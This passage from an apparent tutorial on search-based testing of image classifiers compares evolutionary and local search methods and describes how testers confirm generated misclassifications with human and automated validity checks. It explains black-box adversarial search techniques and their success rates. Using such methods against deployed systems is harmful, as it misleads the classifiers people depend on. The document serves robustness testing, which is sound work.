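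In this invented example, each round has five candidates, of which two survive. The seed is the 9 with a margin of 0.42 and the latent vector (0.3, −1.0, 0.5, 0.8). The permitted range is −1.2 to 1.1, and the initial step size is 0.1.

| Round | Step size used for new candidates | Margins | Survivors | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | A 0.40, B 0.45, C 0.36, D 0.43, E 0.41 | C and A | 0.1 |
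| 2 | 0.1 | C 0.36, A 0.40, F 0.38, G 0.39, H 0.44 | C and F | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | C 0.36, F 0.38, I 0.21, J 0.37, K 0.30 | I and K | 0.1 |

In the first round, C is (0.3, −0.8, 0.4, 0.8) and A is (0.4, −1.1, 0.5, 0.9). Joining the first half of C to the second half of A gives (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, 0.9). Mutation turns this into F, (0.4, −0.7, 0.5, 0.8).

None of the three children in the second round beats C, so the best margin stays at 0.36 and the step size doubles. The next child takes its first entry from C and the rest from F, which gives (0.3, −0.7, 0.5, 0.8). The larger noise changes it to (0.6, −0.5, 0.4, 1.2), and clamping reduces the last entry to 1.1. The result is candidate I. Its margin of 0.21 is well below C's 0.36, so the step size returns to 0.1. If one of the next children has a margin of −0.03, the search returns that child's image and stops.

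Survivors enter the next round unchanged, so the best margin cannot get worse as long as the generator always produces the same image from the same vector. If the best margin stays the same, no child improved on it, and the doubled step lets the next children land outside the area just tried. After an improvement, small steps explore the new area more closely.

Other algorithms respond to failure in the opposite way. The classic one-fifth rule for evolution strategies enlarges the step if more than a fifth of mutations succeed and shrinks it if fewer do. It suits a search closing in on a minimum, where large steps overshoot. A test that stops at the first negative margin does not need to reach a minimum, so overshooting does less harm, unless the larger step changes what the image shows.

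### The size of a mutation

The table compares the two initial step sizes that Maryam and colleagues used on MNIST, one of which is ten times the other. An unsuccessful search counts as 250 rounds in the averages.

| Generator | Seeds with a failure, small step | Seeds with a failure, large step | Average rounds, small step | Average rounds, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 245 | 63 |
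| GAN | 8 of 99 | 96 of 99 | 242 | 107 |
| Diffusion model | 44 of 87 | 87 of 87 | 165 | 27 |

A tester who tried only the small step with the VAE might have concluded that the classifier was very robust. The large step produced 99 images, but people judged only 36 of them to be valid and to still show the seed's digit.

The adaptive rule did not close the gap, probably because it doubles the step size only when the search stalls completely. Four doublings would have made the small step larger than the large one. But if tiny steps keep producing tiny improvements, the best margin changes in every round and the step size keeps returning to its initial value. The search then moves slowly towards the boundary until it runs out of rounds.

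Noise also moves a vector farther when the vector has more entries. Adding noise of size δ to each of d entries moves it by about δ√d, which is 20δ for the VAE's 400 entries and 128δ for the diffusion model's 16,384. The two latent spaces have different scales, so these distances are not directly comparable, but longer moves may partly explain why the diffusion model needed the fewest rounds.

The right step size depends on the test. For photographs of teddy bears, the small step with the VAE was enough to produce failures from all 14 usable seeds, in an average of 14 rounds. Trying several step sizes on a few seeds before the main experiment takes little compute and can help avoid a poor choice.

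### Differential evolution on pixels

Differential evolution bases its step sizes on the differences between candidates. Pixel-SOO, the pixel search of Bartlett and colleagues, stores each candidate as a list of altered pixels, each with a position and a new colour. It makes a new candidate by applying one of three operators, chosen with equal probability.

The add operator picks a random pixel of the seed image and adds random noise to its red, green and blue values. It then adds a second pixel with probability 0.5, a third with probability 0.25, and so on until a draw fails, so it adds about 1.6 pixels on average. The delete operator removes one pixel change from a list of at least two, which gets rid of changes that contribute nothing.

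The change operator is the differential part. For each pixel, it looks up the colour in three other randomly chosen candidates, r₁, r₂ and y, and with a probability of 0.9 sets the new colour to

r₁ + 0.8 (r₂ − y).

If the three red values are 200, 150 and 100, the new red value is 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 240. The operator makes large moves while the candidates differ widely and smaller ones as they grow more alike, so the step size doesn't need a schedule. If all the candidates became identical, the operator would stop changing them.

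Bartlett and colleagues had to adjust the formula because most pixels are unchanged in most candidates. If the three other candidates all have the seed's original colour at some pixel, the formula would restore that colour and undo the change. In this case, Pixel-SOO treats the unaltered pixels as black, so the resulting pixel is black.

The search then ranks the 20 parents and 20 children together and keeps the best 20. In the one-pixel attack, each child competes only with its own parent. Ranking all 40 together lets the descendants of one good candidate take over quickly, which speeds up the search but makes the population more likely to fill with near-copies.

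### Keeping one image or a whole distribution

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) presents a local search that modifies a single image rather than a population. Each pixel may differ from the seed by at most 8 brightness levels. The search starts with every pixel at its lower limit and divides the image into square groups. For each group, it tests whether moving all the group's pixels to their upper limits, with the rest unchanged, would improve the score. It then applies all the moves that help at once, splits each group into four, and tests the smaller groups in the same way.

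Suppose an image has four pixel groups and a margin of 0.42. Raising the groups one at a time gives margins of 0.38, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.40, so the first, third and fourth moves help. If their effects add up, making all three at once gives 0.42 − 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.35. The effects would add up exactly if the score were a linear function of the pixels. Zhang and colleagues argue that a linear approximation is good enough for such small changes, and DeepSearch repeats the process from the new image to correct for errors.

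The (1+1) evolution strategy, or (1+1)-ES, also keeps one candidate. Each round, it mutates the candidate to make one child, which replaces the parent if it is better. The only other thing it stores is a step size.

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) carries forward a probability distribution instead of particular candidates. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, describe its three parts: a mean μ, a covariance matrix C that describes which entries tend to change together, and a step size γ. Each round works as follows:

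1. The algorithm draws candidates x = μ + γz, where z is normal noise with covariance C.
2. It ranks them and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ones. If the mean is (0, 0) and the best two candidates are (2, 1) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the new mean is (1.6, 1.0).
3. It stretches C along the directions of the successful moves. In the example, both entries rose together, so later draws will more often raise or lower both.
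4. It compares the path of the mean over recent rounds with the path that random steps would produce. If the actual path is longer, the moves have been pointing the same way, and γ grows. If it is shorter, the moves have been cancelling out, and γ shrinks.

The covariance matrix takes more memory and computation as the number of entries rises. For n entries it contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is about 4.7 million for a 32 × 32 colour image and more than 11 billion for a 224 × 224 one. Qiu and colleagues therefore searched for 32 × 32 patterns of change and enlarged them to the size of the photograph.

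Pure random search draws every candidate independently and remembers only the best so far.

| Algorithm | What it carries to the next step | Where new candidates come from |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Nothing that affects the next draw | Independent draws |
| (1+1)-ES | One candidate and a step size | Noise around that candidate |
| DeepSearch | One image and its division into groups | Moving one group at a time to its other limit |
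| Genetic algorithm | 10 vectors and a step size | Crossover and noise |
| Pixel-SOO | 20 lists of altered pixels | Adding, deleting and differential changes |
| CMA-ES | A mean, a covariance matrix and a step size | Draws from the distribution |

CMA-ES only requires the best candidates to be identified, so a person can do the ranking. Salamati and colleagues showed people a set of up to 20 changed images, all with a new label, and asked them to pick those closest to the original.

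Salamati and colleagues compared CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm on 100 MNIST digits, allowing each 720 queries. Both misled the classifier every time, but CMA-ES did so with much smaller changes. On the first of two networks, its average change per pixel was 0.9% to 6.6% of the brightness range, depending on the digit, compared with 13% to 19% for the genetic algorithm. Part of this gap may come from a bisection step they added to CMA-ES, which moves a misclassified image back towards the original. Their score used only the label and the distance from the original. Among correctly classified images, it favoured those that had changed least, so it gave neither algorithm any guidance towards a first error.

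Qiu and colleagues compared (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES with natural evolution strategies (NES), which uses random draws to estimate which way to move. Each algorithm had a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. On ResNet-50, when each pixel could change by at most 1% of the brightness range, (1+1)-ES found an error for 22% of the photographs, NES for 36% and CMA-ES for 84%. When each pixel could change by up to 9%, all three succeeded for at least 95%. The differences were larger when the search aimed for a chosen wrong label, with (1+1)-ES succeeding for 6%, NES for 4% and CMA-ES for 77%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES benefits from its population, since they ran the other two with one candidate at a time. But CMA-ES also learns a covariance matrix, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

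### Counting queries

The maximum number of queries in a population search is the number of candidates times the number of rounds. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) uses this definition for QuEry Attack, a genetic algorithm that changes pixels.

| Search | Candidates × rounds | Maximum queries per seed |
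|---|---|---|
| Salamati and colleagues, CMA-ES | 4 × 180 | 720 |
| Maryam and colleagues, genetic algorithm | 25 × 250 | 6,250 |
| Bartlett and colleagues, Pixel-SOO | 20 × 400 | 8,000 |
| Qiu and colleagues, CMA-ES | 25 × 400 | 10,000 |
| Lapid and colleagues, small images | 70 × 600 | 42,000 |
| Lapid and colleagues, ImageNet | 70 × 1,200 | 84,000 |

Maryam and colleagues' algorithm re-evaluates its 10 survivors in every round, although their scores have not changed. Storing those scores would reduce the maximum number of queries from 6,250 to 25 + 249 × 15 = 3,760.

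Most searches stop well short of the maximum. The VAE needed 63 rounds on MNIST, or about 1,600 queries. Pixel-SOO needed an average of 32 rounds, or 640 queries, on the VGG16 network.

Grouping pixels saves queries because each query tests many pixels at once. Zhang and colleagues measured this on two CIFAR-10 networks. When DeepSearch began with single pixels, its successful searches took an average of 462 queries on an ordinary network and 2,292 on one trained to resist small changes. When it began with 4 × 4 groups, the averages were 247 and 963, and it succeeded just as often.

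Test generation can also work without repeated rounds. LATTE, the method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), pairs each seed with example images from other classes and makes one changed latent vector per pair. With one example from each of the nine other digits, a seed would need nine queries. Because there are no later rounds, LATTE cannot correct a candidate that falls short of the boundary.

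The number of queries is a good measure of cost when a service charges for each one, but a poor measure of running time. A graphics card can evaluate the 25 candidates of one round together, so 6,250 queries take 250 consecutive steps. (1+1)-ES would need 6,250 steps because each child depends on the result of the one before. If generating the images takes longer than classifying them, as it does with a diffusion model, running time is the better measure.

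### Guided search and random search

A search algorithm is useful only if it finds more failures, or finds them sooner, than random trials with the same budget. Random trials can be surprisingly hard to beat. If a random candidate is misclassified with probability p, the chance of finding at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A random sample of 6,250 candidates has a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure if 1 in 1,000 candidates fails, a 46% chance if 1 in 10,000 fails, and a 6% chance if 1 in 100,000 fails. Guidance from a fitness function therefore matters mainly when failures are rare among the candidates the test permits.

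In two studies of ImageNet classifiers, searches that started from random changes could succeed within a few queries when large pixel changes were allowed. Qiu and colleagues did not test random search separately, but their algorithms begin with random noise. On ResNet-50, their median search needed only one or two queries when pixels could change by up to 9% of the brightness range. QuEry Attack starts with random vertical stripes. On Inception-v3, its median was one query when pixels could change by up to 24 brightness levels out of 255, and 276 queries when they could change by up to 6.

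Lapid and colleagues also compared QuEry Attack with Square Attack, a guided random local search that changes a randomly chosen square of pixels and keeps the change only if it improves the score. At the 6-level limit on Inception-v3, Square Attack needed a median of 263 queries and succeeded about as often as QuEry Attack. QuEry Attack borrows its stripes and squares from Square Attack, so its population and crossover seem to have added little here.

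The clearest comparison of guided and unguided search on images comes from the one-pixel attack, where differential evolution beat random search, though the margin is uncertain. Merabishvili and colleagues also found more faults on three image datasets with guided mixing of latent codes than with random truncation, but the two methods also generate images differently.

Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, compared genetic and random search more carefully, using Code2Vec, a network that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. Both searches changed 350 Java programs without affecting what they do, for example by adding an unused variable or wrapping an expression in a condition that is always true. The genetic algorithm kept the combinations of changes that hurt the network's predictions most, while the random search kept adding randomly chosen changes.

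Applis and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects how many parts of the predicted name match the real one. In the same amount of time, genetic search reduced the score from 0.50 to 0.40, and random search reduced it to 0.47. They describe these as drops of 10% and 3%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative drops are 20% and 6%. They also state that genetic search needed fewer changes for the same effect.

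When Applis and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean reciprocal rank as the score, genetic search no longer did better than random search. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the correct name in the network's list of suggestions. The researchers found the result puzzling because the search on F1 had raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.56 to 0.68 as a side effect, so large changes were possible. They suspect the cause is either the search set-up or the fact that the network's developers had trained it with F1 in mind.

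No algorithm is best for every system. *DreamTest* (2026) tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, using a low-compute model of the simulator to predict which starting conditions will make an agent fail. In its single-model version, local search found the most new failures in a parking task, while simply ranking the proposals was best in a driving game. Although these agents are not classifiers, the result is a good reason to include a random baseline, and perhaps a second algorithm, in any new test.

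### How runs go wrong

A search has stalled when its best score stays the same for many rounds. Applis and colleagues stopped a run after eight such rounds, and most of their runs ended this way after about four of the six hours allowed. In Maryam and colleagues' algorithm, the step size is another warning sign, reaching 1,024 times its initial value after ten stalled rounds. The larger initial step they used was a thousandth of the range of the latent values, so by then the noise is as large as the whole range. Clamping then moves many entries to the ends of the range, and the children have little in common with the seed.

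A poorly designed fitness function can stall the search even if the algorithm works properly. Applis and colleagues used one weighted sum to reward both a low F1 and a small number of changes. Each additional change lowered F1 by about as much as it raised the penalty for changes, so the sum barely moved and the search behaved much like random search.

A population of near-copies is harder to notice because the scores may look good, but plotting the average distance between candidates in each round reveals it. Crossover between identical parents returns the same vector, so only mutation can produce anything new. Small populations are more prone to genetic drift, in which variety disappears by chance. Applis and colleagues had only 10 candidates and used a high mutation rate of 50% to prevent this. The version of DESIGNATE in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground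 Truth* (2025) keeps an archive of earlier images and gives a bad score to any new image too similar to one of them.

Seeds that the classifier already gets wrong produce failures that the search did not cause. Bartlett and colleagues found an example when running their baseline attack, BMI-FGSM. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck before the attack changed anything, possibly because the code prepares images differently. The attack then changed the label from "garbage truck" to "Model T", which counted as a success although both labels were wrong. Checking the seed first prevents this only if the check uses the same image preparation as the search. A success after zero rounds is a sign of a problem with the seed.

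The last common problem is reporting only the best of several runs, which can make an unreliable method look almost as good as one that always works. If a search succeeds in 20% of runs on a given seed, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

### Repeated runs and effect sizes

The outcome depends on random numbers, so testers should run each algorithm several times per seed input, with a different random start each time. Bartlett and colleagues used ten runs per image. Applis and colleagues used ten per program for each of two algorithms and two scores, for a total of 14,000 runs. They chose a smaller sample of programs to make the repetitions feasible.

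The first figure to report is the success rate over all runs, with the number of seeds and the query limit. Bartlett and colleagues compared two success rates using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both methods were equally good. With ten runs per method, the test can detect only large differences. If one method succeeds in all ten runs and the other in six, the two-sided probability is 8.7%, above the usual 5% threshold; if the other succeeds in only five, the probability is 3.3%.

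Reports of query counts should state how they count unsuccessful runs. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with the 1% limit, (1+1)-ES averaged 1,008 queries in its successful runs. Counting every unsuccessful run as 10,000 queries raises the average to 8,010, and the median is 10,000 because most runs failed. The first figure alone makes the weakest algorithm look the fastest, since it leaves out the images on which the algorithm failed. Averages also hide skewed results. On VGG-16 with the 5% limit, the same algorithm averaged 2,006 queries, with a median of 3.

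To compare quantities such as the number of queries, both Applis and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test with an effect size, the Vargha-Delaney statistic Â₁₂. When every run of one method is paired with every run of the other, Â₁₂ is the share of pairs in which the first method does better, counting ties as half. If method A needs 100, 200 and 300 queries and method B needs 150, 250 and 400, A needs fewer in six of the nine pairs, so Â₁₂ is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

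The rank-sum test checks whether two searches differ, and the effect size Â₁₂ measures by how much. In the Code2Vec study, genetic and random search both had an F1 of 0.50 in the initial generation, to two decimals. The difference was still statistically significant, with a p-value below 1%, but Â₁₂ was only 0.59. By the tenth generation, Â₁₂ had reached 0.99, meaning that genetic search did better in almost every comparison. Maryam and colleagues therefore call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 5% and the effect size is more than negligible.

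## Checking that a misclassification is a real error

A search counts a failure whenever the classifier's label for an image differs from the seed's label. To find out whether the classifier is wrong, testers need to check whether the image is valid and whether it still belongs to the seed's class.

### Three images of a 9

Suppose a search starts from the example 9 and returns three images, all of which the classifier labels 4.

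| Image | What people see | Valid | Label-preserving | The label 4 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin stroke at the top of a closed loop | A 9 | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Loop wide open | A 4 | Yes | No | Right |
| A few disconnected smudges | No digit | No | Does not apply | Neither right nor wrong |

The search returns three failures, but only the thin-stroked 9 is a real error. The open-looped image is no longer a 9, but labelling it 7 would also have been an error. Studies that count a failure as an error only when the image still belongs to its original class miss errors of this kind.

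*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the domain. Ordinary programs can reject invalid inputs, as a square-root function does when given a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures will label a photograph of a car as some animal.

Validity and realism are different properties. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) takes the stricter view that a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test input, even if people can identify the object. The stricter rule makes sense for a classifier that will only receive photographs.

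### Why a low margin often means an ambiguous image

Minimising the margin moves an image towards the classifier's boundary between two labels. In a good classifier, this boundary is close to where people also become unsure which label is right.

Suppose a number t, from 0 to 1, controls how open the loop of a 9 is. People see a 9 when t is below 0.45 and a 4 when it is above 0.55, and they are unsure in between. A search increases t from 0 and stops when the classifier's label changes.

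- If the classifier switches from 9 to 4 at t = 0.30, the search returns an image that people still see as a 9. This is a real error.
- If it switches at 0.50, the search returns an image that people cannot place either.
- If it switches at 0.60, the search returns an image that people see as a 4, so the reported failure is a correct answer. This classifier does make errors between 0.55 and 0.60, where it labels a 4 as a 9, but the search overlooks them because the label still matches the seed's.

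When a classifier is more accurate, a search can have fewer real errors to find, and a larger share of the misclassifications it does find can be doubtful. Riccio and Tonella report that people in their earlier DeepJanus study were more likely to reject failures found for a high-quality classifier than for a low-quality one.

The representation being searched also matters. Kang and colleagues argue that a search over pixels can flip the label by adding noise that leaves the image's meaning unchanged. A search over a latent space that contains only realistic images can't do this, so an image that confuses the classifier will tend to confuse people as well. This argument depends on the classifier doing well on realistic images.

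The high confusion scores that people gave SINVAD's images support this. But an image gets the maximum score of 5 if people rate it 3 for both classes, and also if they rate it 1 for both because it resembles neither. Kang and colleagues note that the score does not directly measure validity.

Requiring the wrong label to win by a larger margin would exclude near-ties, but it wouldn't ensure that the misclassification is a real error. In a latent space, the extra search steps may turn the 9 into a clearer 4.

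### Five generators judged by 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the seed image, and DeepXplore changes its brightness or covers parts of it. SINVAD changes latent vectors, Feature Perturbations changes the values in the first layers of a generative model, and DeepJanus moves the curves that outline a digit. Every digit seed was a 5 and every ImageNet seed was a pizza, so the results may differ for other classes.

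Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task. All except DeepJanus, which has no suitable model for photographs, also produced 20 for ImageNet. Two people labelled each image with the class it showed or marked it as outside the domain. Riccio and Tonella discarded images whose validity the two people disagreed about.

Each table cell gives the number of images that both people judged valid, then the number of those that kept the seed's label. The label counts were calculated from the published percentages.

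| Generator | MNIST, of 100 | SVHN, of 100 | ImageNet, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 99 / 98 | 70 / 35 | 20 / 19 |
| DeepXplore | 75 / 69 | 52 / 41 | 18 / 17 |
| SINVAD | 96 / 56 | 67 / 6 | 6 / 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 / 50 | 61 / 28 | 20 / 20 |
| DeepJanus | 96 / 89 | 46 / 4 | not tested |

SINVAD's house-number images show why testers need both checks. People recognised 67 of the 100 images as house numbers, but only 6 of those still showed a 5. The other 61 were convincing pictures of a different digit. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did worse than Feature Perturbations on the harder datasets because it did not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training.

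Adding faint noise, as DLFuzz does, produced the highest share of real errors on MNIST, at 98 of 100 images. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened an image until it was almost completely white or black. DeepJanus did well on MNIST but badly on SVHN, where representing images as outlines turned colour photographs into black-and-white shapes.

Even DLFuzz kept only half the labels on SVHN. Some of the lost labels may be due to the original photographs, which are small and blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits. People disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of the SVHN images, depending on the generator. Showing the same people unaltered house numbers would reveal how often they misread the originals.

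### From misclassified to confirmed

Maryam and colleagues used almost the same procedure for their three types of generative model, with 364 assessors, two per image. They restricted the surveys to workers with an approval rate above 95% and included a question with an obvious answer to filter out careless participants.

The table covers the images from the searches with the larger mutation step. Each cell gives the number of misclassified images, then the number that both people judged valid, then the number of valid images that kept the seed's label.

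| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Of the 1,104 misclassified images in the table, 687 were valid, and 363 of those (33% of the total) also kept their label. This rate varied widely, with people confirming 86% of the diffusion model's pizzas, 36% of the VAE's MNIST digits and 7% of the GAN's CIFAR-10 images.

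A tester who compared generators only by raw failures would choose the wrong one. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most misclassified images (95) but the fewest confirmed misclassifications (4). On CIFAR-10, it had 37 confirmed misclassifications and the GAN had 5, a ratio of about 7. The paper's text gives this ratio as 32, which does not match its table.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger mutation step reduces validity or label preservation across all models, but it may do so for individual models. With the smaller step, the diffusion model produced 66 misclassified house numbers, of which people confirmed 15 as real errors. With the larger step, it produced 95, of which people confirmed 4.

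The validity percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable. Both studies describe disagreements as excluded, but Maryam and colleagues divide by all misclassified images, so a disagreement lowers the generator's percentage. Riccio and Tonella divide only by the images on which the two people agreed. For example, SINVAD's 67 valid house numbers are 90% of the 74 images with agreement, but 67% of the 100 it generated.

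### Truncation as a way to get more valid images

A tester can also try to improve the images before anyone checks them, for example by using truncation to make them more typical. At each truncation setting, Merabishvili and colleagues searched until they had 25 images near a class boundary that changed the classifier's label, then asked two people whether each was a valid example of its source class. This question combines the validity and label checks.

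The table shows selected MNIST results for searches that use style mixing. Lower settings mean stronger truncation.

| Truncation | Seeds tried | Images judged valid, of 25 | Valid failures per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 504 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Chosen for each seed | 161 | 15 | 9.3 |

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.019 for the difference between 20 and 11. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because 0.6 was the best of five truncation levels. The assessors also knew which class they were supposed to see, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful digit. With the same truncation, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 and from 23 to 24 on FashionMNIST.

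The last column is what Merabishvili and colleagues call the fault rate. They define it as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong, but their published figures are valid failures divided by seeds tried (at 0.6, for example, 20 / 455 = 4.4%), so they measure how productive the search was rather than how often the classifier errs.

Choosing the truncation separately for each seed more than doubled this productivity, because the search could use seeds that it would otherwise have discarded. This mainly saved computation. People still had to look at 25 images, and they confirmed 15 instead of 20.

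### What automated validators miss

Checking images by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that estimate whether an image is valid. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training set. The VAE should reconstruct images accurately if they resemble the training data and poorly if they don't, so a poor reconstruction is a sign that an image lies outside the domain.

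SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error, the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy. It fits a curve to the errors on the training images and rejects images whose error is above a threshold. The tester sets the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, at which SelfOracle would reject about 1 in 10,000 ordinary images.

DAIV works more like a likelihood test. Its VAE predicts a mean and a spread for every pixel, and the score falls when the actual values are improbable under these predictions. A pixel value that differs from the mean by 0.1 is unremarkable when the predicted spread is 0.1 but very improbable when it is 0.02. DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and it picks the threshold that best separates these from in-domain images.

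The validators accepted 84% of the generated images on average over the three tasks. This average weights the 80 ImageNet images as heavily as the 500 images in each digit task. Counting every image equally lowers the figure to 78%.

Riccio and Tonella also compared the validators with people and found that they reached the same verdict 78% of the time, which they describe as a good match. However, people judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have scored 88% on the same measure. Of the 95 images that both people in a pair rejected, which are the ones a tester needs the validators to catch, DAIV rejected only 40 and SelfOracle 29. All but 10 of these rejections by DAIV, and all of those by SelfOracle, were of DeepJanus's house-number images. People agreed on 76 of the house-number images and recognised 46 of those as house numbers, but DAIV rejected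 all 76 and SelfOracle rejected 75.

On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected. The images they rejected, 138 by DAIV and 60 by SelfOracle, had all been recognised as digits by people. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, so faint background noise can make a readable digit unlike the images the VAE was trained on. ImageNet photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to rebuild almost anything, so both validators accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks.

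Automated validity checkers such as SelfOracle test whether an image resembles the training set, whereas people judge what it means. These programs also cannot check whether a changed image still has its original label. If a 9 is changed into a perfect 4, it resembles the training digits and would probably pass. *XMutant* (2025), another test generator, used SelfOracle to check validity and also asked people which digit they saw, which covers both checks.

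Similarity thresholds compare an image with the one it came from. Merabishvili and colleagues required a structural similarity of at least 0.95 and a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2, but people still rejected 14 of the 25 untruncated MNIST images that passed. Similarity to a poor starting image is not evidence that an image is valid. Merabishvili and colleagues show an untruncated digit that people rejected even though the classifier had labelled it as expected.

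Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* why misclassifications need a reliable validity check. In their ImageNet experiment, SINVAD produced a misclassification from every seed, but it generated invalid inputs such as black images because its VAE could not model the photographs adequately. Ranking the four generators by failure rate alone would have put SINVAD first.

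Mzoughi and colleagues measured how natural the images looked using LPIPS, which compares the features that another neural network extracts from two images. Lower values mean greater similarity. SINVAD's value on ImageNet was 0.94, the worst in the study. They report that high failure rates often went with less natural images, but on MNIST the generator with the most failures also had the best LPIPS, 0.12. A clear 9 in a new handwriting would score poorly because it is far from its seed, and the study had no human judgements to compare with the scores.

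Several measures may work better than one. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines 13 image-comparison measures with human labels for some of the images, using active learning to select the images most useful to label. Measures based on pixels and on extracted features both helped, and they mostly contributed different information. This approach reduces labelling, but people still have to provide examples of valid and invalid images for the domain being tested.

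### Sampling and labelling failures by hand

When a search returns too many failures to check individually, testers can check a random sample to estimate how many are real. The following procedure combines the precautions above with a few additions.

1. Remove failures whose seeds the classifier already got wrong. Keep one failure per seed, so that slight variations of an image do not count repeatedly.
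2. Draw a random sample from the remaining failures. Picking the clearest or most striking ones would bias the estimate.
3. Mix in unaltered test images. If people often misread those, the images are hard to read or the assessors are careless.
4. Show each image to at least two people, without the seed's label or the classifier's. Ask which digit they see, and offer all ten digits, "not a digit" and "cannot tell".
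5. Compare the answer on which they agree with both the seed's label and the classifier's.

Suppose a search produced 800 failures from 800 seeds, and two people label a random sample of 200.

| Answer | Images | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the seed's digit | 72 | 72 |
| Both see the same other digit | 56 | 6 |
| Both see no digit | 36 | 0 |
| They disagree or cannot tell | 36 | Unknown |

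Of the 56 images that show another digit, the classifier labelled 50 as people did and 6 differently. The sample therefore contains 72 + 6 = 78 confirmed errors, or 39%. At that rate, 0.39 × 800 = 312 of all 800 failures are real errors.

The sampling uncertainty is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 200) = 0.068,

so the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 46%, or roughly 258 to 366 errors. It would be slightly narrower if it took into account that the sample covers a quarter of all the failures.

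The 36 unresolved images add a second uncertainty. If all of them were real errors, the share would be 114 / 200 = 57%, and the estimate would rise to 456. Leaving them out gives 78 / 164 = 48%, or about 380 errors, but this assumes that ambiguous images are as likely to be real errors as clear ones, which is probably false. It is safer to count them as unconfirmed and report their number separately. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* similarly reports the share of images that people marked "Unsure" as an ambiguity score.

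It also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement between assessors for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each accept 80% of the images, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, which is much weaker agreement than 85% suggests. A low κ may result from careless assessors, unclear instructions or images that nobody can interpret reliably.

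If the failures come from several generators, the tester should estimate the share of real errors separately for each generator and weight it by that generator's number of failures. Suppose generator A produced 600 failures and generator B produced 200, and people confirm 50 of 100 sampled images from A and 10 of 100 from B as real errors. The estimate is 0.50 × 600 + 0.10 × 200 = 320 real errors. Pooling the samples would give 60 / 200 = 30%, or 240 real errors, which is too low because B makes up half the sample but a quarter of the failures.

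### Why a failure count is not an error rate

Even a perfectly checked list of failures does not show how often the classifier will be wrong in use. That rate depends on how often each input occurs:

error rate in use = Σₓ P(x) × e(x),

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. A search looks for inputs with e(x) = 1 and provides no information about P(x). If digits with a particular broken loop make up 1 in 100,000 of those on real forms, misreading all of them causes about 10 errors per million digits. This is true whether the search returns one such image or 500.

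The MNIST classifier that Maryam and colleagues tested was 99.46% accurate, yet the search with the VAE and the larger step produced confirmed failures from 36 of 99 seeds. These results are compatible because a search can reject thousands of correctly classified images before it reports one failure.

The failure rate also depends on whether the tester divides by the number of seeds or the number of generated images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mzoughi and colleagues, DeepHunter found at least one failure for 72% of the seeds, but only 6% of the images it generated were failures. Neither percentage measures how often the classifier errs in use, and a larger search budget could raise the share of seeds with a failure even if the classifier stayed the same.

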